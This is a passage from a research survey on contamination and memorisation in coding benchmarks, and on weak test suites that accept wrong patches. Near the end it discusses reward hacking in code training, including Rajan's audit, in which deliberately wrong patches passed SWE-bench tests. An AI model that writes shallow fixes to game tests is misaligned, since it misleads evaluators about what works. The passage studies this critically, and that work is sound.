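Riddell and colleagues checked whether the matched problems were easier by testing CodeGen-NL, a model trained on a different collection, The Pile. Of the 104 MBPP problems with a perfect match in The Stack, only two also had one in The Pile. StarCoderBase solved 71.2% of the 104 and 33.8% of the rest. CodeGen-NL solved only 11.5% of the 104, compared with 19.6% of MBPP as a whole, so the matched problems were not generally easier. The same check isn't possible for HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 problems with a match in The Pile also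 had one in The Stack.

StarCoderBase scored 41.6% on MBPP with the matched problems and 33.8% without them, and the difference of about 8 points gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Some of that difference may come from ordinary learning, because a perfect match isn't always a copy. For example, one MBPP solution counts the numbers in a list that are at least zero, and its "perfect" match was an unrelated function that counts values of at most zero. Seeing many small counting loops should make a model better at writing them.

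A model can also fail a problem when similar solutions were in its training data. One MBPP problem is to compute the sum n + (n−2) + (n−4) and so on. Programs similar to the solution appeared at least ten times in the training data, yet StarCoderBase wrote a function that added up every whole number below n. Riddell and colleagues suggest that the hard part was understanding the description, and that the similar programs didn't help with that.

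### Inferring what a model trained on

Most companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for traces of it in what the model writes. A membership inference attack is a method for guessing whether a particular item was in a model's training set. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed one for coding benchmarks, CGMIA, in *Keep Evaluation Fair*.

The researchers first train a stand-in, or "shadow", model on half of a set of benchmark problems, then have it solve all of them. For each answer, they record how closely it resembles the reference solution, how many tests it passes, how predictable the text was to the model, and embeddings of the generated and reference code. They train a classifier on these features to distinguish the problems the shadow model trained on from those it didn't. They then apply the classifier to the answers of the model they want to investigate.

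Zhao and colleagues tested this on four small models and eight benchmarks. Given a random leaked problem and a random unseen one, the classifier scores the leaked problem higher 89% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. An earlier method based only on predictability was right about 40–50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. In a more realistic test, CGMIA found over 65% of 108 APPS benchmark problems known to be in StarCoder-7B's training data. The model's pass@1 on these problems was 4.9 times its score on the others.

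The main results probably overstate how accurate CGMIA would be in practice. The researchers deliberately trained the four models on the benchmark problems, which may leave clearer traces than a few copies among terabytes of other text. In addition, half of the problems in each test had been leaked. For one model, CGMIA found 89% of the leaked problems, and 89% of the problems it flagged had been leaked, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 11% of the unseen ones.

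If only 50 of 1,000 problems had leaked, CGMIA at the same error rates would flag about 45 of them and about 105 unseen problems, so only three in ten flags would be correct. This makes the method more useful for finding problems to investigate than for proving that a developer trained on them.

### Asking for details the prompt does not contain

Another approach is to withhold information needed for a task and see whether the model can supply it anyway. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models the name of a project and the text of an issue, but no code or list of files, and asked which file needed fixing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

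Some of this is legitimate. An issue can mention the file or include sample code that reveals the folder, so Liang and colleagues also calculated the results without such issues. A model may also know how a popular project arranges its files, as an experienced contributor would. To distinguish this knowledge from memory of particular tasks, they added newer issues from the same projects and issues from other popular projects.

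In another test, they deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked the model to write them using the issue, the function names and the rest of the file. They measured how many of the five-token sequences in its answer also appeared in the real function (a token is a word or part of a word).

| Source of the tasks | o3 named a correct file, issues with path hints excluded | Claude Opus 4's overlap with the real function |
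|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70% | 34.9% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 63% | 28.7% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 50% | 18.2% |
| Other popular projects | 47% | 13.9% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the models remember both specific tasks and the 12 projects in SWE-bench. The drop from the first row to the third is evidence that they remember something more specific than a project's layout. But OpenAI's reviewers had removed vague issues from SWE-bench Verified, so the right file may simply be easier to guess from its issues. A model's ability to rewrite an old function mainly shows that it knows the project's code, since a fix often changes only a few lines.

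In the most direct test, Liang and colleagues gave models the lines just before each change in the gold patch and asked them to continue. The models reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7% (o3-mini) to 31.6% (Claude Opus 4) of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. Long exact matches would be hard to explain without memorization, but a model could guess a short one from the surrounding code. They report no comparison with newer tasks for this test.

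### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the audit it published in February 2026, OpenAI used one model to probe others. The investigation began after GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, many because their tests require details the issue doesn't mention. For example, one Django task requires a new parameter called edit_only. The issue doesn't ask for it, but GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1.

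This is useful knowledge of Django, and the model could have learned it from the public release notes without seeing SWE-bench. The effect on the score is the same, because a programmer who had only the issue and the old code would have no reason to choose that name.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's identification number, description, gold patch and tests. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to draw out what the other model remembered, and could change its strategy after each answer or write the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task had appeared and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". Another judge checked the strong cases to make sure that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and OpenAI's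 staff reviewed the examples it published.

All three models recalled at least some fixes in detail:

- GPT-5.2 received a task number and part of a sentence from a Django issue. It named the right file and function and produced the exact new condition in the gold patch, which stops a login check early if the username or password is missing.
- Claude Opus 4.5 received a task number and a short description of an issue in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. It named the file and the method, and quoted the four lines of code that the patch removed, along with the comment above them.
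- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task number. It gave details of the issue, which concerned line breaks at the end of usernames, and the gold patch's changes with the correct line numbers.

The Gemini example is the hardest to explain without prior exposure, since the number contains no hint about usernames. It also suggests that the model saw SWE-bench itself, or a page that discusses it, because the link between that number and the issue comes from the benchmark. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reports a similar test in which human experts revealed each issue piece by piece and checked whether the model added details that weren't yet in the prompt.

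The audit shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI didn't report how many, or how much this raised any score. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so GPT-5.2 gained at most 6.2 points from them. Exposure may also have helped on other tasks, and it may have made no difference on tasks that the model could solve anyway. OpenAI concluded that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflect meaningful progress. The evidence that models had seen the tasks is therefore not enough to support this conclusion, which also rests partly on the faulty tests found in the same audit.

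Researchers know little about how much contamination affects scores in general. According to *Causally Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Benchmarks*, most contamination experiments have used multiple-choice questions and similar formats, and comparatively few have covered tasks such as coding. Public availability alone also doesn't reliably indicate that models benefit from having memorized a benchmark. *Quantifying Memorization Advantage in Code LLMs* examined Defects4J and CVEFixes, two collections of real bugs and security fixes that researchers often suspect have leaked into training data, and found little evidence that the models it tested benefited from memorization.

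### Problems newer than the model

One remedy is to write new problems. To create LBPP, Matton and colleagues hired people with experience in competitive programming, who wrote problems from scratch or took inspiration from textbooks that weren't freely available online. Reviewers checked that a web search didn't easily turn up the problems, and rejected about a third of the suggestions as unoriginal, too easy or ambiguous. But the researchers published LBPP so that others could use and inspect it, and they acknowledge that they can't control its further distribution.

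A more lasting solution is to keep adding problems and record when each one appeared. In LiveCodeBench, Jain and colleagues collect problems from the programming-contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and label each with its contest date. An evaluator looks up the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends, and counts only problems from after that date. If the developer hasn't published a cutoff, the evaluator uses the model's release date.

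The dates can also help to detect contamination. If a model had seen the older problems, its score should fall at about its own cutoff. Jain and colleagues found several such drops:

- DeepSeek's base model with 33 billion parameters solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September 2023, the month in which DeepSeek released its models.
- GPT-4o's LeetCode score fell sharply in late 2023, close to its official cutoff.
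- Codestral, a code model from Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems from May 2023 to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

Harder contests could also lower scores, but they should affect every model at the same time, and these models' scores fell at different times. Other models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large, showed no significant change over the months. The drops were also mostly confined to LeetCode, while scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly stable. Together, these patterns are good evidence that some models had trained on LeetCode problems. The size of each drop is less certain, because a two-month window contains only about 40 LeetCode problems, which gives a standard error of about 8 points at a score near 50%.

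SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live test models on whole repositories. They keep collecting recently resolved GitHub issues, so an evaluator can choose tasks that are newer than the model. Each task needs a working copy of the project as it stood before the fix, and both benchmarks use automated tools to build these copies.

Problems published after a model's training cutoff are a clean test only for a limited time, because people post solutions and the next generation of models can train on them. A fair comparison also has to use problems published after the latest cutoff of any model in it. LiveCodeBench had 612 problems from the 16 months between May 2023 and August 2024, none of which is new to today's leading models. If one model's training data ended in November 2023 and another's in April 2024, only the problems from the last four months were new to both. That would be about 150 problems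 if they were spread evenly over the period, with a standard error of about 4 points for a score near 50%.

The method also depends on accurate cutoff dates. A developer may continue training a model on newer data after the main training run, and outside evaluators can't easily check whether it has. Even a new problem may resemble an old one, since contest writers can reuse ideas.

### What AI companies disclose

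AI companies now acknowledge memorisation in the announcements that promote their scores. Ganhotra quotes two examples from 2026. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, it put an asterisk on the model's score on the public part of SWE-bench Pro and wrote that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro two months earlier because its own probing found fewer and milder cases of memorisation there, and none in which a model reproduced a complete gold patch. A footnote in Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 says that "memorization screens flag a subset of problems" in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version.

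Anthropic gave more detail in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical document released with the model. *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of that part of the card, explains that a Claude model compares each generated patch with the gold patch and estimates the probability that the model memorised it. Copied code and distinctive comments raise the estimate, but similarities that any competent programmer would produce don't count. Anthropic could then check how the scores changed when it left out problems whose solutions the model might have memorised. According to *Section 6*, a summary of the card's chapter on capabilities, the new model's SWE-bench gains remained however strictly Anthropic filtered the problems.

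This is good evidence that the gains didn't come mainly from copying known patches. A filter for copied text may still miss a patch that depends on one remembered fact but is otherwise original. In the Django task, for example, GPT-5.2 needed only the name edit_only to get past an obstacle.

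## Rewriting familiar tasks to separate memory from skill

Besides searching for copied text, evaluators can test for memorisation by changing the parts of a task that a model might recognise, keeping the correct solution the same, and measuring how far the score falls. For example, an evaluator could rename incr_list to shift_values and reword its description, and the answer would still be one line that adds one to each element. A model that can program should solve both versions, but one that recalls the answer from the familiar wording may fail the second.

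This kind of change, a meaning-preserving rewrite, works on existing benchmarks, requires no access to the training data, and can produce a fresh version of a task for every test. However, a score can also fall after a rewrite for reasons unrelated to memory.

### Why a lower score is not enough

Names help readers understand code, even code they have never seen. In *When Names Disappear* (2025), Le, Pham and colleagues gave GPT-4o a program for the game Minesweeper. With the original names, the model correctly summarised it as a Minesweeper game. After the researchers replaced the names, it described grid updates line by line and never identified the game. Disguised code also made human programmers slower and less accurate in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026), although in Python they sometimes did better after a simple renaming.

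For a model that has seen the original tasks, the drop therefore has at least two parts:

drop on seen tasks = memory lost + cost of the new form

On tasks the model has never seen, there is no memory to lose, so any drop is the cost of the new form. If this cost is the same for both sets of tasks, then

memory lost = drop on seen tasks − drop on unseen tasks

This is why an evaluator needs to apply the same rewrite to unseen tasks as well.

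Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *ALIAS*, tested this with models whose exposure they controlled. The tasks were to write specifications in TLA+, a language that engineers use to describe how a system should behave and check the design for errors. The researchers divided 111 tasks into two halves and trained one copy of a model on each half, so every task was familiar to one copy and new to the other. They then replaced the names in each task with random strings. Measured by whether the specification behaved correctly, the drops in percentage points were:

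| Model | Tasks it had trained on | Unseen tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 8.2 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.9 | 1.3 | 3.6 |

Gemma lost 4.9 points on tasks it had trained on, and Qwen lost the same amount on tasks it had never seen, so the size of the drop alone does not show whether a model had trained on the tasks.

Even with this design, the effect of memory on correctness was too small to measure reliably, because the 95% confidence intervals for both differences include zero. Memory was easier to detect in the probabilities the models assigned to the reference solutions. Training on a task raised these probabilities, and renaming removed about half of the increase.

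The grader can also cause a drop. When Bisharat and colleagues gave the renamed tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, its score fell from 28.3% to 18.2%. This is weaker evidence of memorisation than it looks, because the benchmark's grader looks up parts of the specification by name, and in 78 of the 111 tasks the description leaves out at least one required name. A model might guess the original name "BarrierProperty", but not its replacement, "Bvwcdylhaazalut". On 90 tasks that the researchers could grade by behaviour alone, the drop was only 3.1 points for Opus 4.8 and zero for GPT-5.

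Some rewrites preserve a program's behaviour but make the task harder for anyone. In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modified the repositories in SWE-bench Verified by routing imports through chains of extra files, adding decoy files and moving constants elsewhere. The average resolve rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the models opened almost three times as many files. Li and colleagues use the drop to study how well models combine information from several files. Because the changes would slow a human programmer too, the drop is weak evidence of how much the models rely on memory.

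### SchrodingerRepo

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (September 2026) describes SchrodingerRepo, the most detailed attempt to apply this method to whole repositories. The paper begins with the recall experiment mentioned earlier, in which experts revealed each SWE-bench Verified issue piece by piece. For every model, the experts found clear evidence of leaked information on more than 65% of the tasks, and the model recalled part of the actual patch or tests on more than 18%.

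The second figure is stronger evidence because the first includes cases where a model only named the right file or function. The experts judged only SWE-bench Verified tasks, so it's unclear how often they would have seen apparent recall on tasks too new for a model to remember.

SchrodingerRepo then changes each task at four levels:

1. Problem statement: one language model paraphrases and reorders the issue, and another checks that no requirement has disappeared.
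2. Names: a translator replaces the project's own names for files, modules, classes and functions. For example, QuerySet might become LedgerSuite, and "Query" then becomes "Ledger" in other names too. Names from Python and outside libraries stay the same.
3. Layout: functions and classes appear in a different order within a file, as long as the program still loads correctly.
4. Code: a language model rewrites the code around the bug in a different form with the same behaviour, including the bug.

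The third and fourth levels affect only the files or passages that the gold patch changes, because rewriting whole repositories would cost too much.

The researchers checked these two levels by running the benchmark's tests. The pass-to-pass tests had to keep passing, and the fail-to-pass tests had to keep failing, which confirmed that the bug was still there. An engineer reviewed the reworded issues, and reviewers inspected 100 random tasks at each level.

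Renaming needed a different check because it never alters the stored files. The translator changes what the model sees and converts the model's commands back to the original names before running them. A translation error could make a capable model fail, so the result for this level depends heavily on how well the translator works.

The researchers ran the models with mini-swe-agent, the simple scaffold described earlier, and averaged the results over three rewritten versions of each task. The resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified were:

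| Version of the tasks | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% | 56.7% |
| Reworded issue only | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% | – |
| New names only | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% | – |
| New layout only | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% | – |
| Rewritten code only | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% | – |
| All four changes | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% | 42.3% |

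With all four changes, the scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Gemini's score fell the most, but its drop isn't directly comparable with the others because, to save money, the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage, where any effect of memory should be largest.

Renaming had by far the biggest effect. Alone, it caused DeepSeek's entire drop, most of GPT-5.1's and more than half of GPT-5.4-mini's. Rewording the issue made almost no difference, perhaps because the model could still recognise the project's own names.

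The models also took many more actions on the rewritten tasks, with the average rising by 62% for GPT-5.1, 76% for GPT-5.4-mini and 116% for DeepSeek. For GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek, more than 80% of the additional actions were spent finding and understanding code, and the rest were spent editing and testing. DeepSeek often ran small pieces of code to see what they did, while GPT-5.4-mini mostly searched and read files. DeepSeek explored more and lost fewer points. The scaffold stopped each attempt after 250 actions, so some of the failures may be tasks on which a model reached the limit.

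One Django task shows where the extra work comes from. Django automatically creates methods with names like get_FOO_display, and the issue reports that it overwrites a user-written method of the same name. In the original repository, the agent took 37 actions to search django/db/models for this pattern, find the code that creates the methods, and add a check for an existing one.

In the rewritten version, the folder was called storage_engine/object_models and the methods had names like render_FOO_label. The agent listed directories and searched the source and test files until it found the right code. It then read the surrounding logic, tests and configuration files, and built a small example to confirm what the code did. After 217 actions, it submitted the same patch.

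The case shows that familiar names save a lot of searching, but not whether the model remembered this particular task or knew Django in general. Renaming the folders would make either kind of knowledge less useful.

### The control on newer tasks

To check whether the rewrites made tasks harder, the researchers applied all four to 110 tasks from SWE-rebench that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27% of the tasks both before and after the rewrites, but used 8% more actions and 22% more input tokens on the rewritten versions. The researchers conclude that the rewrites remove familiar cues without making the tasks harder.

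The result is evidence against some other explanations. If the translator had often broken commands or the new names had been generally confusing, the model should have solved fewer of the new tasks too.

But 17.27% of 110 is only 19 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost 11.2 points, or 24% of its original score. Losing 24% here would mean losing four or five of the 19 tasks, while losing 11.2 points would mean losing about 12, which would have been hard to miss. The proportional comparison may be fairer, because a model can only lose tasks that it was able to solve.

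Chance could hide a loss of that size. Suppose the rewrite changed the outcome of six tasks, three in each direction. The 95% margin of error on the net change would be about

1.96 × √6 ≈ 4.8 tasks.

Averaging over several rewritten versions would reduce this somewhat, but the sample would still be small. The 19 tasks are also probably among the easiest of the 110, and the model may need less knowledge of the project to solve them.

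The researchers ran this control only on GPT-5.4-mini and found that new names did not lower its score. That result may not hold for DeepSeek or Gemini, because in the TLA+ experiment new names lowered scores on unseen tasks by 4.9 points for one model and 1.3 for another.

GPT-5.4-mini can't have trained on the fixes for these 110 issues, but it may have trained extensively on some of the repositories, since new issues can come from old projects. The additional work was greater in popular, long-standing projects. The control therefore compares old issues with new ones but doesn't cleanly compare familiar code with unfamiliar code. If many of the projects were familiar and a larger test still found no drop, that would suggest that the loss on SWE-bench Verified comes more from memorization of particular tasks than from familiarity with the projects.

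In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with Java bugs. They renamed functions and variables, turned "for" loops into "while" loops, and made other small changes that human raters in earlier work had considered natural. On Defects4J, an older collection of bugs, all seven models' success rates fell by 4 to 16 points. On GitBug-Java, a newer collection, the success rates of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did not drop, while GPT-4o-mini's fell by 8.7 points.

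This fits the memory explanation for the first two models, but the newer collection again provides little data, with results for 37 bugs for Claude, 17 for GPT-4o and 15 for GPT-4o-mini. The models could also have seen some of these bugs in training, because the bugs date from January to October 2023 and the training data ended around that October.

The drops on Defects4J are also partly a product of how De Koning and colleagues chose the bugs. For each model, they counted only bugs that it had fixed at least once in ten attempts on the original code. This favours bugs on which the model was lucky the first time. Suppose a model has a 6% chance of fixing each of a large set of bugs, whether or not anyone rewrites them. Its average on the bugs that it fixed at least once would be

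0.06 / (1 − 0.94¹⁰) ≈ 13%,

and on a second set of attempts it would return to 6%. StarCoder2, the weakest model in the study, fell from 13.9% to 6.1%, so selection alone could explain nearly all of its drop. The bias is much smaller for strong models, which fix most of their bugs repeatedly.

Differences between bugs provide better evidence. For the four open models, De Koning and colleagues could measure how predictable each original file was to the model, a rough sign of familiarity. The drop was largest for the most familiar files. For three of the models, it grew again for the least familiar files, which suggests that unusual code is also easier to disrupt.

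### Other ways of rewriting tasks

The earliest work in this area studied reliability. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied more than 30 kinds of change to HumanEval and MBPP prompts, including typos, paraphrases and different code formatting. One model correctly completed a function called remove_lowercase but failed when it was renamed removeLowercase. Human annotators judged by majority vote that the changes preserved the exact meaning in 90% of the examples they checked.

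*ReCode* measures worst-case performance. The researchers made five random versions of a prompt for each kind of change, and a model got credit only if it solved all five. CodeGen-16B, the strongest model they tested, solved 30.5% of the HumanEval problems normally but only 12.8% when it had to withstand all ten kinds of change to the description, which meant solving up to 50 versions of each problem. A model with a 95% chance of solving each version would pass all 50 about 8% of the time if the results were independent. The score is a reasonable test for a product whose users will word their requests in many ways, but it doesn't estimate how much a model has memorised.

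EvoEval, introduced in *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* (Xia, Deng and Zhang, 2024), went further by using GPT-4 to turn HumanEval problems into seven new sets. Two sets only reword the descriptions, while the other five change the task, for example by adding requirements or combining two problems. A problem about counting vowels might become one about counting only lowercase vowels.

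On average, 51 models scored 39.4% lower on the altered tasks than on HumanEval. Much of this drop must come from difficulty, since several of the sets are harder by design. The differences between models are more informative. The drops ranged from 19.6% to 47.7%, and some models that ranked high on HumanEval ranked much lower on the altered tasks. Overfitting could explain these differences, but so could differences in how well models handle complicated problems.

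*DyCodeEval* (Chen, Pusarla and Ray, 2025) changes only the story around a problem, aiming to keep the difficulty constant. It uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to invent a setting, fit the inputs to it and rewrite the description. One original problem is to split a string into words. In the new version, which the same program solves, the programmer works on a recommendation system and has to split users' posts into words for analysis.

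The researchers tested the method on models they had deliberately contaminated. After they trained Llama-3.2-1B on leaked benchmark problems, its pass@3 on the original problems rose from 22% to 82%. They also gave the model one attempt at each of three rewritten versions of a problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt passed. This score fell from 17% to 13% after the training, which showed that the model had learned the answers to the original problems without getting better at programming.

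That is a convincing demonstration for heavy, deliberate contamination in a small model, but an ordinary leak might produce a much smaller gap. Even before the leak, the model scored 5 points lower on the rewritten problems, and about one rewrite in twenty was inconsistent with the original in manual checks. Chen, Pusarla and Ray therefore looked for public models that scored unusually high on the original problems given their scores on the rewritten ones. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B stood out on both HumanEval and MBPP, which they interpret as possible contamination.

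A rewrite can also aim to make a benchmark more realistic. In *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025), Garg, Steenhoek and Huang rewrite SWE-bench issues to resemble developers' requests to a coding assistant. A GitHub issue is often a careful report with an example and an error message, whereas a request to an assistant may be a single line. If the new version omits such details, a lower score partly reflects missing information. That score may still be a better guide to everyday performance, but it's weaker evidence that a model had memorised the original issue.

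Rewriting doesn't always lower scores. In *RTL-BenchMT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that write code for designing computer chips. They rewrote each task description four times, in different styles such as a tutorial or a formal specification. CodeV, a model fine-tuned for hardware code, had the largest drop, 9.6%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek declined slightly, while Llama improved by up to 6.1%.

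Llama did better with the new descriptions, so they were probably not much harder in general, and CodeV's loss probably has a cause specific to that model. CodeV may have memorised benchmark tasks, or its training may have made it too dependent on one style of description.

The researchers count a task as overfitted if the model passes the original version and fails a rewritten one. This can mislabel a single task, because a model with a 50% chance of solving either version would pass the first and fail the second a quarter of the time by luck. It would fail the first and pass the second equally often, so the difference between the number of pass-to-fail and fail-to-pass changes is more useful. CodeV had the most changes from pass to fail, and Llama had the most from fail to pass.

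### What the drops mean for private code

A developer's private code base usually has names and folders that no public model has seen, so a score on the original SWE-bench Verified probably overstates how well a model will do there. The score on the renamed version should be closer, but a private project still differs from a renamed copy of Django in important ways.

First, names in private code usually make sense. LedgerSuite is a poor name for a class that handles database queries, and a company's developers would probably have chosen a clearer one. In this respect, SchrodingerRepo may exaggerate the loss on private code. Clear names can help a model a great deal. When Le and colleagues replaced the names in a set of realistic Python classes, GPT-4o's score for summarising them fell from 87.3% to 58.7%. On programming-contest code, where most names are already short and generic, it fell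 only from 73.4% to 70.1%.

Second, a renamed Django keeps the same architecture and much the same division into files, and a model may benefit from knowing these even when the names are different. A private project may have an unfamiliar design as well as unfamiliar names, so the loss there could be greater than SchrodingerRepo suggests.

The increase in token use is easier to predict than the drop in success rate. On the rewritten SWE-bench Verified tasks, the three models tested on the full set used between 2.6 and 3.6 times as many input tokens as on the originals. On the new SWE-rebench tasks, the increase was only 22%, perhaps because GPT-5.4-mini already had to explore more. A developer who pays by the token may therefore pay more when the code is unfamiliar, even if the model still finds the fix.

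In SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5's resolve rate was 62% lower on tasks from startups' private code than on the public tasks. Unfamiliar names are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because GPT-5.1 lost only 19% of its score when SchrodingerRepo rewrote SWE-bench Verified. The models and tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that the startup tasks were also harder in other ways.

Some of the lost performance may be recoverable. Li and colleagues had agents first explore the repository and summarize its relevant structure, then use the summary while solving the task, and results on their modified repositories improved. A company could try the same approach on bugs its developers have recently fixed, checking the model's fixes with the tests they wrote at the time. This would also measure the model's success rate on the company's own code, instead of estimating it from a renamed public project.

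## Tests that accept wrong code and reject correct code

A benchmark score also depends on how well the tests distinguish correct programs from wrong ones, even if the model has never seen the tasks. A test suite can produce a false pass, where a wrong program passes every test, or a false failure, where a correct program fails at least one.

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median of [5, 1, 3] is 3. If the list has an even number of items, the median is the average of the two in the middle, so for [4, 1, 2, 3] it is 2.5. The reference solution also stops with the error message "no data" if the list is empty, but the task description doesn't mention this. Three programs would get these results from three test suites:

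| Program | Weak tests (odd-length lists only) | Fair tests (odd and even lengths) | Over-strict tests (also require the message "no data") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts the list and returns one middle item, which is wrong for even lengths | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Computes the median correctly but returns None for an empty list | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Copies the reference solution from memory | Passes | Passes | Passes |

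Both faults reward overfitting: weak tests favour programs that handle only the tested cases, and over-strict tests favour memory of the reference solution.

The effect on the score is easy to calculate. Let c be the share of a model's programs that are correct, a the chance that a wrong program passes, and b the chance that a correct one fails. Then

score = c(1 − b) + (1 − c)a

Suppose 60% of a model's programs are correct (c), and the tests accept 20% of wrong programs (a) and reject 10% of correct ones (b). The score is then 54% + 8% = 62%, which is close to the true 60% only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. If the next version of the model has memorised the details that the strict tests require, b falls to zero and the score rises to 68%, although the model writes no more correct programs than before.

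### Wrong programs that pass

HumanEval was an early example of how much weak tests can matter. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* built the larger test suite described earlier by having a language model suggest inputs and then altering them automatically to produce many more, which gave about 80 times as many tests. With these tests, pass@k fell by an average of 13.6% to 15.3%, according to the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023).

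This approach suits short functions because the reference solution can supply the right answer for any new input. Repository tasks are harder to test. An issue rarely defines what should happen in every case, and the tests come from the pull request that fixed it. The developer wrote them to check that fix and had no reason to anticipate every way another programmer might get it wrong.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes additional tests for SWE-bench Verified in two stages. In the first, a language model reads the issue, the gold patch and the original tests, and writes more tests. The system looks for new tests tied too closely to the gold patch, such as ones that demand an exact error message, and makes them more general. It then traces the nearby lines that affect the changed lines or depend on them, and asks for tests that run the ones existing tests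 miss.

A test can run a faulty line and still pass, so the second stage creates "mutants", altered versions of the gold patch that pass the original tests. To resolve one issue, Astropy must accept data-file commands in any mixture of upper and lower case. The gold patch also accepts "NO", which marks missing data, in any mixture. A mutant accepts only "NO" and "no", and it passes because none of the original tests uses "No".

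Three language models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves like the gold patch. If a mutant with different behaviour passes, the system writes a test to reject it. If a mutant with the same behaviour fails, the system loosens the test that rejected it.

Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard. All the patches had passed the original tests, but the new ones rejected 2,184 (19.78%). The rejected patches came from 251 of the 500 tasks. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, moving it from first place to fifth. An earlier tool, UTBoost, had strengthened the tests for only 10 tasks.

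Simply asking for more tests accounted for most of the effect. The initial tests lowered the average score by 10.3 points. Adding tests for missed lines increased the drop to 11.3 points, and adding the mutants increased it to 14.6.

Some of the rejected patches are plainly wrong. Sphinx, a documentation tool, has code that converts parsed Python back into text. With one agent's patch, that code turned the valid expression A[()] into A[], a syntax error, and the original tests didn't include that case. Yu and colleagues examined 100 rejected patches by hand and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes.

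### Are the new tests fair?

Tests based on the gold patch can also easily reject correct alternatives. In one pytest task, the program crashes when it displays binary data. The gold patch shortens the displayed text to 42 characters, and a generated test required the same limit, which the issue never mentions. A test like this would reward a model for remembering the limit from the gold patch.

Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found over-strict new tests in 53 of them, which they corrected before calculating the results above. Excluding those 53 tasks still leaves 1,683 rejected patches, about 15% of the total. They also compared the language models' votes with human judgements on 100 mutants, and the two agreed on 98.

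The 98% figure is evidence that the models could tell whether two versions behave differently, but not that the issue rules out one of them. One Django task is to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must contain text. The gold patch converts the password to text first. The new test uses a password that isn't text, and 25 patches failed because they left out the conversion. A careful programmer might have included it, but a reviewer could reasonably call it an unstated requirement.

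Some of the 2,184 rejected patches may therefore be acceptable, and some patches that passed are probably wrong in ways the new tests also miss. This makes 15% to 20% a reasonable estimate of the share of false passes, but not a firm upper or lower limit.

The results look more like a general measurement error than overfitting by particular models. All 30 agents lost between 10.6 and 18.4 points. Their ranking changed substantially, but their original scores spanned only 8.4 points. In a separate comparison of models using the same simple scaffold, none of the top ten moved by more than one place.

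Yu and colleagues suggest that rewarding models for passing tests during training encourages shallow fixes. This effect could raise every model's score by a similar amount, so the models' stable ranking doesn't rule it out. Demonstrating the effect would require comparing models trained with and without these rewards.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) tried to measure whether weak tests raise models' scores. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote deliberately wrong patches for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and on 14 of them at least one wrong patch passed the tests. Across 134 leaderboard submissions, scores were 14.1 points higher on those 14 tasks than on the other 35, after adjusting for human ratings of difficulty.

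Rajan gives a margin of error of about 2.3 points, which is much too small. It treats the submissions as independent evidence, but they all attempted the same 49 tasks. If average solve rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin for a comparison of 14 tasks with 35 is about

1.96 × 30 × √(1/14 + 1/35) ≈ 19 points.

The 14 tasks could have been easier by chance, or easier in a way that the ratings didn't capture.

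Rajan tried to repair the weak tasks by having a language model write new tests, but 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result failed on the gold patch. One of them expected Django's escape function to turn HTML codes into ordinary characters, when the function does the reverse. A second language model had reviewed and approved this test. Running every new test on the gold patch, as SWE-ABS also does, catches such errors, but it can't catch a test that the gold patch passes and other correct patches fail.

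### Stronger tests for programs and specifications

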